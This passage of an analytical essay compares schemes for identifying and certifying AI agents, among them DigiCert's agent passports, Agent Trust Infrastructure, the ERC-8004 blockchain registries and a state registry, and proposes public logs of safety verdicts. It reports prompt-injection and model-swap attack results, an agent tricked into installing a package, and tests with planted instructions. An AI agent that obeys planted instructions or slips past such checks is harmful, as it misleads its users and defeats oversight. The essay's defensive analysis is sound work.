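| DigiCert | A CA that the agent's owner names | Identity, permissions and a responsible person | It soon expires, or the owner's control system revokes it | Not specified |
| ATI | The organisation that runs the agent | Identity and, optionally, the approved model, tools and instructions | The organisation puts it on a revocation list | Each partner organisation, for itself |
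| ERC-8004 | Anyone | That someone registered, rated or checked an agent | Reviewers can mark a rating as revoked, but nobody can delete it | Nobody, though readers can ignore entries |
| State registry | The state or a body it appoints | The legal owner and the agent's authority | Permissions can have an end date | The state |

### DigiCert's agent passports

DigiCert launched its system in spring 2026, with the part for agents still a preview, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *DigiCert launches AI Trust architecture for agents*. Each agent gets a "passport" that lists the systems it may use, what it may do there and which person is accountable for it. DigiCert's *The New Trust Architecture for AI* (2026) describes how another company would check a visiting agent:

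1. The agent's owner publishes a policy record in the DNS, under its own domain name.
2. The agent contacts the other company and presents its credential.
3. The company's gateway, a checkpoint for incoming requests, looks up the owner's record.
4. The gateway admits the agent only if the CA named in the record issued the credential and the owner permits this kind of request.

DigiCert's sample record is for IBM's domain and lists DigiCert as the certificate authority. It allows IBM's agents to read everything, but to write only to Jira, a program for tracking work. It also requires gateways to reject agents that fail the check.

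DigiCert's plan improves in one respect on the web's system, in which website owners can list their permitted CAs in a DNS record but only CAs check it. Under DigiCert's plan, the relying party checks the record, so it would reject an IBM agent certified by a careless CA that IBM had never listed. However, anyone who controls the DNS can change the record, and the attackers who hijacked three country domains in September 2026 could have done so.

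DigiCert does not explain who could exclude a certificate authority (CA) that broke the rules. An owner such as IBM could name a different CA, but a dishonest owner would look for a lenient one to name. Companies that run gateways would therefore need something like a browser's root store, which lists the CAs the browser trusts.

DigiCert also wants to use the DNS to control what agents do, arguing that "every AI agent action starts with a DNS query". This is an exaggeration, since an agent can delete files on its own computer without looking up an address. In one of DigiCert's examples, an attacker tricks an agent into installing a package from an unapproved source, and the system blocks the connection. The system would not have blocked the malicious versions of LiteLLM, which were on PyPI, a source that most Python programmers would approve.

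### Agent Trust Infrastructure

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) proposes a design for organisations whose agents work together, such as universities that exchange student records. Every organisation runs a certificate authority (CA) for its own agents. Two organisations that want to cooperate exchange their CAs' public keys, and each accepts certificates from the other's CA only for that organisation's agents. An intruder who took over one of these CAs could impersonate only that organisation's agents, whereas DigiNotar's intruder could impersonate Google, Skype and Facebook.

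There is no root authority above the organisations. If a partner's certificate authority (CA) turns out to be unreliable, an organisation can stop accepting it without asking anyone. However, each organisation has to judge all its partners itself. Eight organisations form 28 pairs, but 1,000 organisations that all worked together would form 499,500.

The credential can also list the agent's approved model and tools and include a hash of its system prompt, the standing instructions that its operator gives it. The computer running the agent then sends a signed report of the current set-up with each request, and the recipient compares the report with the credential. This can expose a change of model even if the agent's key and certificate stay the same. But a hacked computer could send a false report. The agent's own organisation also decides which set-up to approve, so an agent can match its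 credential and still be unsafe.

Nguyen and Husain tried 14 kinds of attack on agents that used five models. Without ATI, the agents withstood 43% of the attacks, mostly because the model refused to cooperate. With ATI, they withstood 84% and completed ordinary tasks about as often as before. ATI blocked every attempt to swap the model, all of which had succeeded without it. Prompt injection still worked about half the time with ATI, which doesn't check the data an agent reads for malicious instructions.

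The 84% depends on the mix of simulated attacks, most of which ATI's checks were designed to stop, so it does not predict how well ATI would stop real attacks. The simulation ran inside one program that compared the set-ups directly, so it did not test sending signed reports between organisations. Nguyen and Husain have not built public certificate logs or a way to share revocations, so one partner could reject a stolen credential while another still accepted it.

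### The ERC-8004 registries

A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep in agreement, so no single company controls it. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* defines three registries on a blockchain. The identity registry gives an agent a number and a link to a file that describes it. The reputation registry holds ratings from the agent's clients. The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, such as having someone run the same task again. The agent's owner chooses the validator, who gives a score from 0 to 100.

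The validation registry comes closest to recording safety verdicts, but it is not in general use. In April 2026 it was running only on test networks, according to Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026). *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026) reports that the project had pulled it back for rework by September. A draft extension, *ERC-8294*, would replace the single validator with a network of validators, because an agent's owner could bribe or collude with a single one.

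The identity and reputation registries have been running since January 2026, and most of what they contain is of little use. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 170,000 registrations on three blockchains. Only 3% to 15% of registrations, depending on the blockchain, had a valid description and a working address for the agent. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers behaved like coordinated fake accounts. On the Base blockchain, removing these reviewers' ratings left 87% of the rated agents with no valid ratings. Faking a rating typically cost less than six cents.

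The updated version of *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains by September 2026. It concludes that the registries "certify that a record exists rather than that it means anything". Singh recommends counting only ratings that come with proof of payment. That would help if the payments were large, but about 95% of the agent payments examined in *Web3 × AI Agents* were for less than one cent, so a fraudster could buy thousands of receipts for a few dollars.

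An owner can also sell an agent's identity along with its good ratings. The permanent record lets anyone see who dealt with which agent. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* tries to solve this privacy problem.

### A state registry of agents

Arbel and colleagues propose that agents act through "A-corps", companies that people own and AI agents run. A national registry would list each company's owners and public keys. When an agent wanted to borrow money, the bank would check its signature against the registry, much as a browser checks a website's certificate. The bank could also see the limits of the agent's authority, such as a ban on deals above $10,000.

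One proposal would legally require AI agents to register before taking economically significant actions, and businesses to check the agents they deal with. A business that skipped the check could share liability for any harm the agent caused. The proposal predicts that a voluntary registry would fail because some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with. It advises against using a blockchain because the registry is meant to let the state trace an agent to its owner.

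In the invented case of the designer who lost $50,000, such a registry could help show whose agent installed the malicious skill. It would help less in finding the skill's author, who would be unlikely to have registered under a real name. The designer also could not have used it to check whether the agent was careful about what it installed, since an honest, fully identified owner can still run a badly made agent.

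### Why a safety verdict is not like a certificate

Anyone can create an ERC-8004 entry, so an entry is no evidence of who is behind an agent. DigiCert's passports, ATI and a state registry could establish who is behind it. Web certificates are a good model for that task, but a worse one for judging whether the agent is safe. A certificate authority can directly test whether an applicant controls a domain, and the result doesn't depend on what the website does later, whereas judging an agent safe means predicting how it will behave on tasks nobody has given it yet.

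Even a long test can miss a harmful agent. An agent that causes harm in 3 of every 1,000 tasks has about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 test tasks without causing any. If customers then gave it 100,000 tasks a day, it would cause harm about 300 times a day. This calculation assumes that the real tasks resemble the test tasks, but attackers look for tasks that don't.

Domain owners can also challenge false certificates. Google could identify the ones for its own domains and had every reason to complain. Nobody is in that position when a verifier wrongly calls an agent safe, because the vendor benefits from the mistake and the users relied on the verifier because they could not judge the agent themselves. Vendors will quickly dispute a wrong "malicious" label, so verifiers hear far more about false alarms than about missed dangers. If verifiers relax their checks in response, the complaints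 will stop but they will miss more dangers.

Agents also change after the check. A website's certificate remains accurate even if the owner redesigns every page, but a new model or a new line of instructions can invalidate an agent's safety verdict. DigiCert's solution for medical scanners has the device compare its AI model with the version the regulator cleared and refuse to run if they differ. This suits a model stored on the device, but most agents use a model on another company's servers. The customer cannot inspect that model and has to rely on the provider to say which version is running.

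Special hardware can supply better evidence. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that it can prove which program produced a result and which website the data came from, but not that the data are true. An agent that provably runs the approved software can still rely on false information from a web page.

### What a public log of verdicts could record

The best reply to these objections is that a log can record checkable facts about a verdict and does not need to prove the agent safe. It can record who tested which version, how they tested it, what the result was, and what happened afterwards. Together, these facts show how good a verifier's predictions have been.

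The entry below illustrates how this could work. The agent, the companies and the figures are invented.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent and vendor | TripHelper 4.2, from Example Travel |
| Version tested | Exact model version, with hashes of the code, instructions and tool list |
| Permissions during the test | Read web pages, spend up to $500 |
| Verifier and payer | Example Labs, paid by the vendor |
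| Test | 400 booking tasks with planted instructions |
| Result | The agent obeyed the planted instructions in 6 tasks |
| Valid | 3 March to 3 June |
| Evidence | Link to the full report and a hash of it |
| Related entries | Start of this audit, earlier verdicts, later incidents |

The first few fields resemble the list in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), which argues that an agent's identity should include its operator, software version, permitted tasks and past behaviour. Nobody could edit an entry, so if Example Labs withdrew its verdict, it would add a new entry that referred to the old one.

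A monitor could compare the version in the log with the one a vendor is selling, and warn buyers if they differ. It could also search for different verdicts on the same code, such as the "Pass" and "Review" labels that ClawHub gave to two skills with identical malicious instructions. If the full reports were public, it could find audits with suspiciously similar wording, like the leaked Delve reports. Each verifier could also watch for forged verdicts, which it would recognise because it never issued them, but this check would not catch mistaken verdicts.

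The log's rules could require a public incident report from the verifier within, say, five days of any of these events:

- an agent causes serious harm while its verdict is valid
- another verifier reaches the opposite conclusion about the same version
- the verifier withdraws a verdict because it was wrong
- someone else uses the verifier's signing key

After a few years, buyers could compare verifiers' track records. Suppose two verifiers each approved 500 agents, and 5 of the first verifier's agents later caused serious harm, compared with 25 of the second's. The second verifier may be too lenient, or it may test agents that handle money while the first tests agents that only answer questions. A fair comparison needs agents with similar permissions, which is why the entry records permissions. It also needs someone to report the harm, which vendors will often prefer not to do.

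*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes shared incident databases that only vetted people and monitoring systems can read. That would keep the details of an unfixed weakness from attackers, but also from volunteers like Wayne, who found eMudhra's keys. As with failed audits, it would be better to announce the incident immediately and release the details by a fixed date.

### What already exists

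Much of the technology already exists. Sigstore, a free system for signing software, includes a signing tool called Cosign and a public log called Rekor. DigiCert suggests using a log like Rekor to record when a company registers, changes or retires an AI model. A verifier could use such tools to sign and log a verdict, and anyone could then confirm that the entry existed and that nobody had altered it. The Internet Engineering Task Force is also working on SCITT, a framework for logging signed statements about products.

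Log size should not be an obstacle. *Right to History* (2026), which describes a log of agents' actions, cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed a proof of only about 3 kilobytes. Such a log also needs outside observers. ATI's log of agents' actions can reveal a changed entry, but the organisation that keeps it could delete the latest entries unnoticed because nobody else records how long the log should be.

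Plans to certify AI agents this way lack an agreed format for verdicts, a duty to report incidents, and someone to reject verdicts that are not in the log. Certificate authorities log their certificates because browsers reject unlogged ones. Without similar pressure, probably only careful verifiers would publish their results.

### Who could play the browser's part

Model developers have broad power because many agents depend on a few companies' models. A developer could refuse to serve agents that lack a logged verdict, but the agents' operators could switch to a model they can download and run themselves. Marketplaces could reject unlogged skills, but this would affect only users who install skills through them.

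Insurers could charge more for agents without a good verdict, but higher premiums don't stop an uninsured vendor. Governments can require checks and punish those who skip them. But they act slowly, and people in other countries may not trust a verifier that a government approved.

Payment networks are the closest match to browsers. They handle the transaction at the moment a bad verdict would do harm, they can refuse it without going to court, and merchants cannot easily drop them. Visa already vets AI companies before their agents can use its signing scheme. But a payment network cannot stop an agent from deleting files or leaking private messages, so marketplaces or model developers would have to cover risks that involve no payment.

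### When the gatekeeper also sells agents or verification

Whoever decides which verifiers to accept will often have a stake in the decision. Suppose a model developer sells its own AI travel agent, and a verifier reports that this agent obeys planted instructions more often than a competitor's. The developer could later exclude the verifier for filing an incident report late. Browser makers removed Entrust for late revocations and broken promises, so a missed deadline can be a legitimate reason for exclusion, but it can also be a pretext. Outsiders could tell which it was only if they could see how the developer had treated other verifiers that missed deadlines.

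DigiCert has a different conflict of interest because it sells both credentials and the gateway that checks them. It also sells DNS services, and its *AI Agent Trust Overview* describes a public registry of agents. DigiCert's claim to be neutral is reasonable when it vouches for software on another company's cloud servers, but not when it competes with other certificate authorities. If most companies used its gateways, DigiCert could decide whether its competitors' credentials worked. The open standards it uses make this less likely, because other companies could build gateways that accept the same credentials.

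ERC-8004 has no gatekeeper. One contributor to its public discussion warned that agents could otherwise become "a permissioned integration problem", in which users have to accept whichever agents the big vendors approve. That danger is real, but letting everyone in also admits fake reviewers, as the existing registries show. Under ATI, each organisation chooses its own partners, which works for a group of universities but not for a person who wants to book a flight.

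Browser makers have conflicts of interest too, but several of them decide independently and much of their evidence is public. Certifying agents would likewise require at least two or three independent gatekeepers, each publishing its reasons and giving the verifier a chance to reply. A gatekeeper should also leave the decision to the others when the verifier has tested its products or competes with it. Visa, for example, would have to let other gatekeepers judge any verifier that offered an alternative to Visa's own vetting of AI companies.
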